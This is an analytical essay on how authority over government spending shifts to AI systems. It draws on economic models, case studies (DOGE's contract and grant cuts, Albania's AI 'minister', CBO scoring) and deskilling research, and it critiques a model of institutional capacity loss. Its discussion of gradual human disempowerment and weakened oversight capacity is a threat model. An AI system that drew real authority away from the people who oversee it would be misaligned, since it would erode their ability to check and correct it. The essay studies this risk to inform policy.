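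But Hayek also wrote that only individuals know how much their various aims matter to them. A village's choice between a high wall and a view of the river depends partly on what its residents value. AI could ask every resident and report the answers accurately, but the agency would not have to respect those answers. Residents can vote out a council, while one village has little power over a national agency. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig similarly argue that the political danger depends less on centralisation than on whether the people in charge are accountable.

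An American budgeting reform offers a rough historical test. In the early 1960s the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, introduced the planning-programming-budgeting system (PPBS). It grouped spending by purpose, so analysts in McNamara's office could compare the Air Force's bombers with the Navy's missile submarines as ways of doing the same job. The armed services had previously decided much of this themselves, but decisions moved towards the secretary. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson told civilian agencies to adopt the system. They produced a lot of analysis, but Congress kept voting money in the old categories, and most budget decisions followed the old routine. The Nixon administration dropped the requirement in 1971, while the Defense Department kept a version of the system for decades.

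More information reached the centre in both cases, but it moved decisions there mainly where one person already had authority over the competing claimants and wanted to use it. The comparison is imperfect because McNamara also had more experienced analysts than most civilian agencies. Still, it suggests that a government could give its finance ministry an excellent AI system and see little change in who decides, unless the law or the budget process also changed.

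Within the flood agency, where headquarters does have that authority, some decisions suit centralising much better than others. Moving pumps between towns on the same river during a storm depends on conditions along the whole river, and gauges supply most of the facts. Clearing a culvert mostly affects one street, and headquarters gains little by coordinating it with anything else. To find out whether a new system is moving both kinds of decision to headquarters, the agency could borrow the question that Bloom and colleagues asked about factories. It would record how much each regional office can spend without asking permission, both before installing the system and every year afterwards.

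## How authority over spending passes to AI systems

A spending limit shows a regional office's formal authority, but not whether the office or an AI system advising it has real authority over the spending.

### Why a minister approves what she hasn't checked

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) sets out the model behind the distinction between formal and real authority. A principal, such as a minister, has the right to decide, and an agent, such as an adviser, looks for projects and recommends one. Either may or may not learn what the projects are worth. If the minister learns, she picks her own favourite and doesn't need the advice. If only the adviser learns, he recommends his favourite. The minister could refuse it or choose another, but some projects are disastrous and she can't tell which, so her best move is to approve. The adviser then has real authority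 without formal authority.

Let *E* be the chance that the minister learns what the projects are worth, *e* the chance that the adviser does, and *B* the value to her of her favourite project. *Congruence*, *a*, is the fraction of *B* that she gets on average from the adviser's favourite. Before the cost of her own work, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eaB*.

The adviser controls a share (1 − *E*)*e* of the decisions. The minister gains *B*(1 − *ea*) for each unit she raises *E*, so the better her adviser, the less she gains by studying the files herself.

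Suppose the burden of studying is 1.5*E*²*B* for her, so each extra file is harder to fit into her week than the last. Her best choice is then *E* = (1 − *ea*) ÷ 3. The table compares three invented advisers.

| Adviser | Congruence | Adviser is informed | Minister is informed | Adviser has real authority | Minister's net gain, as a share of *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 0.8 | 50% | 20% | 40% | 0.46 |
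| AI system with the same congruence | 0.8 | 95% | 8% | 87% | 0.77 |
| AI system with lower congruence | 0.5 | 95% | 17.5% | 78% | 0.52 |

The minister loses control because relying on the AI system gives her better results. This is true even of the system in the last row, which is less closely aligned with her aims than her staff are, because it so often finds something worth approving. With these numbers, she would be better off keeping her staff only if the system's congruence fell below about 0.42.

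Aghion and Tirole list conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, including overload, urgent decisions and several superiors who share control. They also explain that a superior might want to give authority away because human advisers put less effort into finding projects if they expect to be overruled. This doesn't apply to software, whose accuracy doesn't depend on how often a minister rejects its advice. A government therefore loses little initiative if people keep the formal right to decide.

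The kind of information also matters. Aghion and Tirole call information "hard" if the other party can verify it at once, and "soft" if it is only a suggestion. If a recommendation comes with the river records behind it, the minister has a chance to reject a bad project, but she learns nothing about the projects that the system left out.

### When better AI makes people try less

Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans extended this reasoning in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In their model, an organisation can give a decision to a person or an AI system. The AI's choices fit the organisation's aims better, but the organisation may need the person to put effort into learning about the options.

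In a simplified example of this conflict, an AI system either finds the agency's best answer to a case or finds nothing. An engineer who studies the case finds her own preferred answer, which is worth 90% as much to the agency. If the AI has authority, her work matters only when the AI finds nothing. If she has authority, she uses the AI's answer whenever she hasn't studied the case, and that answer is worth half as much to her as her own. She studies 80% of cases when the outcome depends entirely on her, and proportionally fewer when her work makes less difference to her.

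| AI finds the best answer in | Engineer decides: cases she studies | Engineer decides: value to the agency | AI decides: cases she studies | AI decides: value to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of cases | 80% | 72% | – | – |
| 40% of cases | 64% | 72% | 48% | 66% |
| 90% of cases | 44% | 90% | 8% | 91% |

The middle system adds nothing if the engineer decides, because she studies fewer cases, which cancels out the system's help. If the system decides, the agency does worse than it would with no AI. Letting the system decide is justified only for the most accurate system, and the gain is only one percentage point.

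Athey and her co-authors conclude that an organisation that needs human effort is more likely to leave authority with the person and to spend less on making its AI reliable. It may even prefer a biased AI. For example, if the engineer found the middle system's answers worthless, she would study 80% of cases again, and the agency would get 80% of the possible value. The model leaves out professional pride and the fear of blame, which also make people check their work. But a post-AGI information system belongs near the bottom row, where an engineer without authority studies 8% of cases and gets little practice.

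Authority can also pass to AI systems because one person has too many decisions to review. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) describes "real machine authority", which arises when human judgement gets worse as it covers more situations. An engineer with 40 hours to review proposals can spend two hours on each of 20 or six minutes on each of 400. With 400, she still signs every file, but the software has made most of the choices.

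### Officials, agencies and voters

Bullock and colleagues follow the consequences through three levels of government: individual decisions, the structure of agencies, and democratic feedback.

AI can remove officials' discretion over individual decisions. Bullock and colleagues use the example of rolling stops, in which a driver slows at an empty junction without fully stopping. These are illegal, but police officers can ignore them. Tesla's driving software had learned the habit from human drivers, and in 2022 the American road safety regulator had the company recall it. The software made every rolling stop visible, so nobody could quietly overlook them. A grants officer who accepts a village's application two days late uses similar discretion. If software enforces the deadline, that choice passes to whoever writes the rules. Bullock and colleagues see one advantage, because strict enforcement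 can expose bad laws and push legislators to fix them.

Within agencies, large AI systems will probably replace offices staffed by officials. An organisation might coordinate thousands of AI agents, and regulation might adjust to new conditions without constant human input. The people who design and maintain such a system could then have more influence over spending than the managers who appear to run it.

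AI could strengthen democratic feedback by helping a government take in the views of millions of citizens, or weaken it by making decisions too opaque for them to challenge. Bullock and colleagues cite Community Notes on the social network X as a good example of automation at scale. The system favours notes that people on different sides of politics find helpful, and anyone can inspect its code.

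Their wider argument draws on the "narrow corridor" described by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which liberty survives when the state is strong enough to provide services and society is strong enough to restrain the state. AI could upset this balance by improving state surveillance or by giving private groups the means to overwhelm public authority.

Authority lost at one level is easier to recover if the other levels still work. A village that misses a deadline can lobby the agency to change the rule, and voters can replace a minister who refuses to change it. The danger is greatest if officials lose discretion, agencies can't change their systems and elections no longer have much effect.

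### Would people let it happen?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, sets out the hypothesis that humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, without any AI system seizing power. Governments tax people's work and employ people in ministries and armies, which, the paper argues, gives them practical reasons to keep the population healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI systems produced most of the income and did most of the administration, those reasons would weaken. Elections could continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring voters. It would also have fewer officials who could refuse an abusive order.

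Unlike Sahoo's route to the same outcome, this one doesn't require AI systems that amplify whatever is salient. A government that drew most of its revenue from a few data centres would have a financial reason to build flood walls around them first, even if it had good information about other valleys. The mechanism has some historical support. Bullock and colleagues cite van Noort's argument that manufacturing employment strengthened democracy by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress.

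Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the predicted result as an effective state run by AI without democratic participation. Jedlička objects that all the feedback in the scenario makes the loss of control worse, and that the scenario leaves out the people who would notice what was happening and organise against it, and the conflict that would follow. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

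The expectation of powerful AI could also cause upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Jedlička calls this kind of upheaval a "social singularity".

This is a good objection to the idea that the drift is inevitable, but it is less reassuring about how the drift would end, because the hypothesis concerns the leverage that resistance needs. A strike by flood engineers works only while the agency can't operate without them, so resistance should be more effective early than the same resistance ten years later. Jedlička uses historical comparisons to show that events could go different ways, but we can't use them to estimate how likely each outcome is.

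Slow adoption would give people more time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations and institutions change at their own pace, so AI's effects will spread over decades even if its abilities improve quickly. Bullock and colleagues, who take the prospect of near-term AGI more seriously, also list obstacles to adoption, including old computer systems, a shortage of skilled staff and public mistrust. The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) warns of government pilot projects that never grow into full services.

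Some controls on AI have outlasted changes of government. A 2020 US executive order told federal agencies to list their uses of AI and set up ways to govern them, and a 2023 order added risk assessments. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in 2025, but his budget office kept many of the structures, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*.

Even if adoption is slow on average, a small team with political backing can make an agency's access to its money depend on a language model within a few weeks.

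### Contracts at Veterans Affairs

In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team created by President Trump, used a language model to look for contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and its results and published an investigation that June. The software had labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", DOGE's word for work that the department could do without. Under the software's instructions, direct support for patient care was a reason to keep a contract.

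The software couldn't cancel anything itself. Department officials could keep any contract on the list, and the department said its staff reviewed the contracts before cancelling them.

ProPublica found serious errors. The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which often left out most of the document. The model valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The engineer who wrote the program acknowledged mistakes and told ProPublica that nobody should simply follow the program's output.

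By June 2025 the department said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica had matched at least two dozen cancellations to the list. One of the matched contracts was for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. In November 2025, Reuters reported that DOGE no longer existed as a central organisation.

The department kept formal authority, but an outside team's definition of dispensable work partly replaced the judgement of the people who managed the contracts. This change of criterion makes the case a transformation, though people wrote the new criterion. How much real authority passed to the model depends on how staff reviewed the contracts. If they read each contract afresh, the list mainly directed their attention. If they had little time and saw only the model's summary, the summary probably settled many cases. The number of flagged contracts that staff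 decided to keep, and their reasons, would help show which happened.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds museums, archives and research in the United States, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Evidence from a later lawsuit, which The New York Times described in March 2026, showed that DOGE staff had used ChatGPT to choose many of them. An employee gave it short descriptions of the grants and asked whether each related at all to diversity, equity and inclusion. The answer had to begin with yes or no and fit into 120 characters.

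The endowment's acting chair had the formal power to keep a grant, but DOGE staff prepared the cancellation letters, which carried his name. Grant holders who disagreed with a cancellation had to go to court.

The question was so broad that ChatGPT connected a museum's new heating and ventilation system with DEI and flagged a documentary about Jewish women who did slave labour during the Holocaust. A short description gives a model little information, and the words "at all" in the question make it more likely to find some connection.

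In July 2025 a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked the cancellation of grants to members of the Authors Guild, finding that the government had probably violated their freedom of speech. Litigation over the cancellations continued into 2026.

All three parts of the test point to transformation. Decisions moved from the endowment's usual reviewers to DOGE staff. A political criterion replaced scholarly merit, and grants that failed it were no longer options. But most of the authority passed from one group of people to another. ChatGPT made the change practical, since two or three employees could not have read 1,400 files in a few weeks. ChatGPT itself had authority only over grants where its yes-or-no answer decided the outcome.

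*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems have become centres of power and that policy should treat them as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. This case complicates that proposal. The paper is right that administrative law still ties delegation, reason-giving and judicial review to human officials, and a 120-character reason gives a court very little to examine. But if the law treated ChatGPT as the actor in this case, attention could shift away from the officials who chose the question and used the answers.

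Other checks had also weakened. Schneier on Security's *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025), an opinion essay, points out that the administration had fired independent inspectors general and that DOGE had avoided or ignored transparency and privacy requirements. The essay still argues that government can use AI well if independent inspectors enforce the rules and the public can see how agencies use it.

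### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement. It had previously helped citizens find documents on a government website. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions about public tenders and make them completely free of corruption.

Reuters noted at the time that the government had given no details of any human oversight. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual ministry, so he held formal authority over it. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional.

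Without records that compare Diella's recommendations with the bids, its errors are harder to assess than the conduct of the people around it. In December 2025 leaders of the state agency that had developed Diella were placed under house arrest while prosecutors investigated alleged tender-rigging. The allegations do not concern Diella's decisions, but they show why automating the final choice can't guarantee an honest tender. Someone who wants a particular company to win can write the specifications so that only that company qualifies, and software that applies them correctly will then select it.

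Giving an AI system the title of minister is weak evidence of the transformation of authority that Rama announced. Officials keep most of the real authority if they draft the tender, set the scoring rules and can change the software. The government could test Rama's claim by publishing each recommendation the system makes, the name of anyone who changed it and the winning bid.

A government that let a language model divide its budget would have little research to consult. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), which looks at how four AI systems allocate social budgets in Spain and Germany, notes that earlier studies examined such decisions only indirectly. Most measured language models' political opinions or used the models to simulate people.

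### Rival scores for Congress

An institution can also have authority over spending without deciding what to fund. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what proposed American laws would cost. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), the law requires an estimate, or score, for nearly every bill that a full committee of either chamber approves, and the office makes no policy recommendations. But a bad score can stop a bill from passing, and a late one can delay it. Sarin's *Broken Budgeting* (2026) cites complaints from members of both chambers that slow scores were delaying the 2023 farm bill.

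AI may weaken the Congressional Budget Office's position. RealClearPolitics' *AI Breaks Another Washington Monopoly* (2026) links to a Washington Post opinion piece of 27 November 2026, which argues that the CBO will face more competition than ever and that this is good for both the office and Congress. Unofficial estimates are already becoming easier to get, even without AI. *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* (2026) says the Congressional Research Service, which published it, has begun using two public tax models to help members of Congress early in drafting. These results are unofficial because the Joint Committee on Taxation produces the official revenue estimates.

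Early estimates could let members consider more options. A member who can test ten versions of a tax credit in an afternoon may find a better one than if they had waited weeks for a score on a single draft. Competitors could also find mistakes in the official figures if they publish their own methods.

But more estimates also give politicians more to choose from. Suppose a bill will cost $50 billion, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of $10 billion. A member of Congress who runs 20 estimates and announces only the lowest will report about $31 billion on average, even if every estimate was made honestly. Real authority then moves from the Congressional Budget Office to whoever picks the number. As long as Congress enforces its budget rules with one official score, picking the lowest estimate can affect the debate more easily than it can change how those rules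 apply to the bill.

Some legislators also use AI to draft budget plans. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative members of the House, used a tool nicknamed the "Byrd Bot" to help draft a plan containing $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026), the tool searches documents and writes provisions that comply with the Senate's Byrd Rule, which requires each provision to affect the budget if a bill is to pass by simple majority instead of with 60 votes. Politicians chose the goal of cutting spending, and Congress still votes. But the tool can change which options they consider, because it may find cuts that staff would have missed or discard ideas that a skilled lawyer could have made compliant.

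### More scrutiny in Whitehall

AI could also help people question a policy before a government spends money on it. In *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026), Gilbert, who formerly led data science at 10 Downing Street, recalls British policies created overnight by "four blokes from the same school". Gilbert argues that in almost every case of failure, nobody had asked the questions that would have revealed the flaws, especially questions for the people who had to deliver the policy.

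Gilbert's main example is a £3.7 billion reform of the probation service in England and Wales, launched in 2014. The Ministry of Justice gave low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paid them partly by results. But reoffending data take two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

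A language model could have flagged in 2014 the question of how the ministry would measure success in time to pay for it. But probation staff, who knew the service, already opposed the reform, and in 2016 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned that the payment model could not work. Ministers might have ignored an AI system's warning too. AI criticism would be more useful for a policy written overnight, when no experienced person is present and the policy would otherwise get no scrutiny.

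The British government has tested a more modest tool called Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations into themes. In May 2025 it announced that Consult had processed more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures and identified nearly the same themes as officials had. The tool mainly changes what officials look at, and they keep their authority and criteria. But an option could drop out of consideration if a proposal made by only one person were lost in a broad theme, so officials need to be able to read the original responses.

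An AI critic would have more influence if people outside the minister's office could see its objections. A department could publish them with the minister's replies before signing any contracts. The minister would keep the right to go ahead, but Parliament could ask why a reply was missing.

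## Whether institutions lose the ability to decide for themselves

An AI critic can give a minister a list of objections, but somebody in the department has to understand them well enough to reply. This takes *institutional capacity*, the ability to analyse a question independently and contest advice. Sahoo predicts that institutions will permanently lose this capacity as they delegate to AI, and treats the loss as a main step towards gradual disempowerment. If the prediction is right, an agency that hands its decisions to AI for convenience won't be able to take them back.

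### A capacity that can only shrink

Sahoo's model calculates each year's capacity, *C*, from the year before:

*C* next year = *C* this year × (1 − δ*D* − α if the capacity goes unused)

*D* is the share of allocation decisions that AI makes without human deliberation. The erosion rate from delegation, δ, is 0.08, and the loss from disuse, α, is 0.09. A flood agency that delegates half its decisions but keeps using its engineers' judgement loses 4% of its capacity a year. One that delegates everything and stops using their judgement loses 17% a year, so its capacity halves in under four years and falls to about 3.5% of the original after 18 years.

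In a second equation, delegation rises as capacity falls, so each loss of capacity speeds up the next. Sahoo concludes that institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years.

That date depends on how much capacity an institution needs in order to recover, and Sahoo doesn't give this threshold. An agency that lost 17% of its remaining capacity each year would reach a threshold of 50% in under four years, 10% in about 12, and 3.5% in 18. Sahoo also gives no formula for how fast delegation rises, so nobody can reproduce the dates from the published equations.

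The dates for institutions that adopt standard safeguards, such as formal channels for contesting AI decisions, don't quite match either. The text puts the point of no return at 25 to 35 years, but the chart of results gives 25 years, give or take four.

The more serious problem is that capacity can never rise in the equation. Each year's capacity is the previous year's multiplied by a number no greater than one, so the model assumes permanent loss rather than deriving it. Sahoo tested slower and faster rates of decline, which moved the point of no return to 40–50 years and 8–12 years respectively. Sahoo took the shared endpoint as a sign of robustness, but any rates would lead to it because all the tests used the same equation. Sahoo also reports that capacity recovers under a full package of reforms, which this equation cannot produce.

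### Adding a way to rebuild

Real institutions hire and train people, and the simplest way to model this is to add a fixed amount of capacity each year. The table starts from 100% capacity and keeps Sahoo's worst case of full delegation and disuse.

| Capacity added each year | After 4 years | After 10 years | After 18 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Sahoo's model) | 47% | 16% | 3.5% | 0% |
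| 5 percentage points | 63% | 40% | 32% | 29% |
| 10 percentage points | 78% | 65% | 60% | 59% |

Recovery also becomes possible. An agency that has fallen to 3.5% and then starts adding 10 points a year is back to 37% after five years and 50% after ten.

Sahoo would reply that institutions won't pay to rebuild expertise, because doing so competes for money with crisis response and with AI systems that already do the job. That may often be true, but then the loss lasts only as long as the institution refuses to pay, and a new government or a bad failure could reverse that decision.

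A real trap also requires something like a shortage of teachers. Suppose the agency can add 10 points a year only while it has at least 20% of its original capacity, because recruits learn from experienced engineers. An agency at 21% then rises towards 59%, while one at 19% falls towards zero. Sahoo's argument depends on such a threshold. The agency is trapped only if it has too few experts of its own and can't borrow any from universities, other agencies or abroad.

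### Where the numbers come from

Sahoo says that published research supports the rates of 8% and 9%, but several of the cited works appear to be about something else. For the claim that complex thinking skills decline by 10–20% a month without practice, Sahoo cites "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". Short-term memory holds things like a phone number for a few seconds and, according to the title, does not decay with time alone. For what organisations lose when people change roles, Sahoo cites "Feeding the beast: Superintelligence, corporate capitalism and the end of humanity". Sahoo also says a 1989 book measured an 8% annual loss of capability after Britain privatised prisons, but Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992.

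The conversion from months to years is also wrong. A skill that declines by 10% a month declines by 72% in a year, and one that declines by 20% a month declines by 93%. But Sahoo uses these monthly figures to support an annual rate of about 9%. If the monthly figures were right, institutions would lose their capacity far faster than the model predicts.

Using both rates may also count the same loss twice. Staff stop practising a task when their organisation hands it over, so a measured loss from delegation already includes the effect of disuse. With the 8% rate alone, an agency that delegated everything would still have 22% of its capacity after 18 years, about six times as much as in Sahoo's version.

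Sahoo's one test against real data uses the American federal budget. Sahoo reports that annual spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in 2020 dollars, and from about 86% of total federal spending to about 52%. These percentages can't be right. The federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007 and $6.8 trillion in 2024, so prevention's share was less than 6% in 2007 and less than 2% in 2024.

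Sahoo may have divided prevention spending by the sum of prevention and crisis spending. The percentages would then imply totals of $174 billion and $177 billion, with crisis spending rising from $24 billion to $85 billion. These dollar figures are hard to check because Sahoo describes the two categories only in general terms and doesn't list the programmes in them.

Even accurate figures would measure spending, not the ability to decide. For example, the caps Congress placed on much of the annual budget in 2011 could have reduced spending on prevention no matter how capable the staff were. Sahoo suggests better indicators elsewhere in the paper, such as how long prevention experts stay in their jobs and how often officials challenge AI recommendations, but the budget case uses neither.

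### Doctors who lose their AI assistant

Direct measurements of people's skills are more useful. The best-known come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas less often when working without AI after the centres introduced such software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the study, which covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 procedures done without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

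Factors other than the doctors' skill could have changed between the two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections to the study. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths also did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled.

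A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
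|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group became significantly worse after losing the AI. The less experienced doctors did better with it, but almost none of that improvement remained after its removal once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, roughly what chance would produce.

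The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no benefit from the software, so they had less reason to rely on it. The trial could also have missed a moderate decline, because its confidence interval for the experienced group allows a detection rate after AI of anywhere from about 23% to 31%.

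If the effect fades, Sahoo's 17% annual loss poorly describes what happens to trained professionals. They would lose some skill while AI is available and recover it when they go back to working alone.

### Short experiments on learning

Most randomised experiments on AI and skill last less than an hour. Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three, with 1,222 people in total, for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). Some participants had a chatbot that could answer every problem correctly. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

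In the largest experiment, on fractions, people who had used the chatbot solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. In a reading test, the figures were 76% and 89%. People who had used the chatbot also skipped more questions, though in the largest experiment that difference could be due to chance.

How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the people without AI. Participants chose how to use it, so existing differences between them may partly explain the gap. Nobody lost money for skipping a question, and Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so the results may show a brief dip in effort more than a loss of ability.

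In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied something closer to learning a job. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The AI group scored 17% lower on a quiz about the library afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. From recordings of every session, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant. In three of them, the programmers asked for explanations or checked that they understood the code, and average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, they left more of the thinking to the AI, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. These averages are rough because few programmers used the assistant in each of the six ways.

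Not every experiment finds harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people with less education did slightly better on a follow-up exercise if they had used AI for the main task, and more educated people did no worse. This follow-up also took place immediately after participants lost access to the AI.

The longest study, a working paper described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), covers 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. It estimates that adopting AI raised their homework marks but lowered their marks in closed-book exams. The students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments, but it suggests that the effect on learners can last.

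Skills also fade at very different speeds. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fitted one model of forgetting to four fields and found rates about 25 times higher in some than in others. Airline pilots' skills faded slowly and students' exam knowledge quickly. A single erosion rate, such as Sahoo's 8%, is therefore unlikely to fit many institutions or kinds of decision.

### From people to institutions

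An agency can keep its ability to decide for itself when individual staff forget their skills, because it has records, colleagues and the power to hire. It can also lose that ability through turnover, even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose the flood agency has ten engineers who can judge a proposal without AI, and two retire each year. If their replacements learn the job by approving the software's answers, after five years the agency will have no engineers who can judge a proposal without AI, even though none of the original ten lost any skill before retiring.

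The Norwegian doctors had all performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, but an institution that uses AI for decades will eventually depend on people who never learned to work without it. The studies of learners are therefore more worrying for institutions than the studies of experienced doctors.

Economists have measured how much organisations forget, mostly in factories. Early work on American wartime shipyards suggested that the yards lost production skills quickly. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records and found much lower rates of forgetting, possibly zero.

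Strikes offer another test, because production workers stop practising all at once. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes research by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski on two American aircraft makers. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. Supervisors and managers took over the production line during the strikes, which kept the knowledge of how to build a plane inside the company. Parts shortages explained much of what earlier researchers had attributed to forgetting.

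These cases are reassuring about short gaps in routine work. They are much weaker evidence about an agency that stops making its own judgements for twenty years, because by then the managers who could have stepped in would have retired too.

Governments have sometimes tried to rebuild expertise after giving it up. Sahoo cites the US Defense Department as an example of expertise permanently lost through contracting. But in 2008, after deep cuts in the 1990s, Congress created a fund to rebuild the staff who plan and manage the department's purchases. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, later reported that their number had grown from about 126,000 in 2008 to about 153,000 in early 2015. Several priority fields, including engineering and contracting, still missed their targets.

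The British probation reform of 2014 was also reversed. In June 2021 the government moved the supervision of all offenders in England and Wales back into a public service, along with thousands of the private companies' staff. Years later, the service was still short of qualified officers.

Both cases suggest that an institution can sometimes recover what it gives away, though neither measures how well officials could judge advice. They also show why recovery could be harder with AI. When a government outsources work, skilled people keep doing it elsewhere, and the government can hire them back. If AI does the work in the agency, at its contractors and in every other country's flood agency, there may be no skilled people left to hire.

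Some lost skills don't matter much. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. They argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values. Their definition concerns individuals, but it is useful for institutions too. The flood agency can safely forget how to calculate river flow by hand, as long as it can still tell whether a forecast is plausible and what a wall would do to the people living behind it.

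People can also become less able to contest an AI system's advice without losing any skill. If the system's reasoning becomes harder to follow each year, an engineer who knows as much as before will catch fewer of its mistakes. Practice alone won't fix this, though a second, independent AI system might help.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker staff

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) offers a more useful model than Sahoo's because it allows for people regaining lost skill. In this model, an organisation uses an automated checker to find errors and also pays for its staff to practise and train. The checker is sometimes unavailable, and the staff then have to find the errors alone. The organisation chooses how much skill to maintain by weighing the cost of practice against the harm from errors.

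A better checker leaves fewer errors for skilled staff to catch, so each hour of practice is worth less while the checker works, and the organisation pays for less of it. The table shows Gan and Gan's simulated results for three checkers after a long period without interruptions.

| Checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
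| Weakest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

When an interruption begins, the organisation with the best checker is almost helpless, but it starts retraining at once and nearly catches up, so most of the danger comes early in each interruption. The organisation's choice is still reasonable on average, because over a long history that includes interruptions it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker.

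These percentages depend on invented costs and rates of skill loss, so they can't predict what a real agency would do. But the mechanism can operate without salient news, bad motives or mistakes, and it grows stronger as the system improves.

Organisations have even less incentive to keep their skills when others suffer from the errors. In Gan and Gan's simulation, when an organisation with the middle checker bears only 30% of the harm, it catches 23% of errors if the checker fails, instead of 50%. A flood agency is in a similar position because residents bear most of the harm from a bad flood wall.

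Retraining takes time, so the agency needs to keep extra skilled engineers in reserve. Suppose it needs ten engineers who can work without AI, loses 10% of them a year and takes four years to train new ones. If the system fails and no trainees are on the way, only about seven of the ten will be left by the fourth year. To have ten left at that point, the agency has to start with 10 ÷ 0.9³, or about 14.

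The reserve helps only if somebody notices that the checker has failed. An outage is obvious, but a checker that slowly becomes less accurate as rivers change may keep producing confident reports. Gan and Gan suggest regularly testing the checker on new cases with known answers.

### Making people practise

Sahoo proposes that the law should reserve some high-impact decisions for human deliberation. Sahoo regards deliberation as a public good that deteriorates through disuse, and accepts slower and less efficient decisions to preserve it. The proposal does not rest on a claim that people would decide better.

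Aviation and nuclear power already require people to stay in practice, as Gan and Gan describe. To carry passengers, an American airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return. All reactor operators also take an operating test every year.

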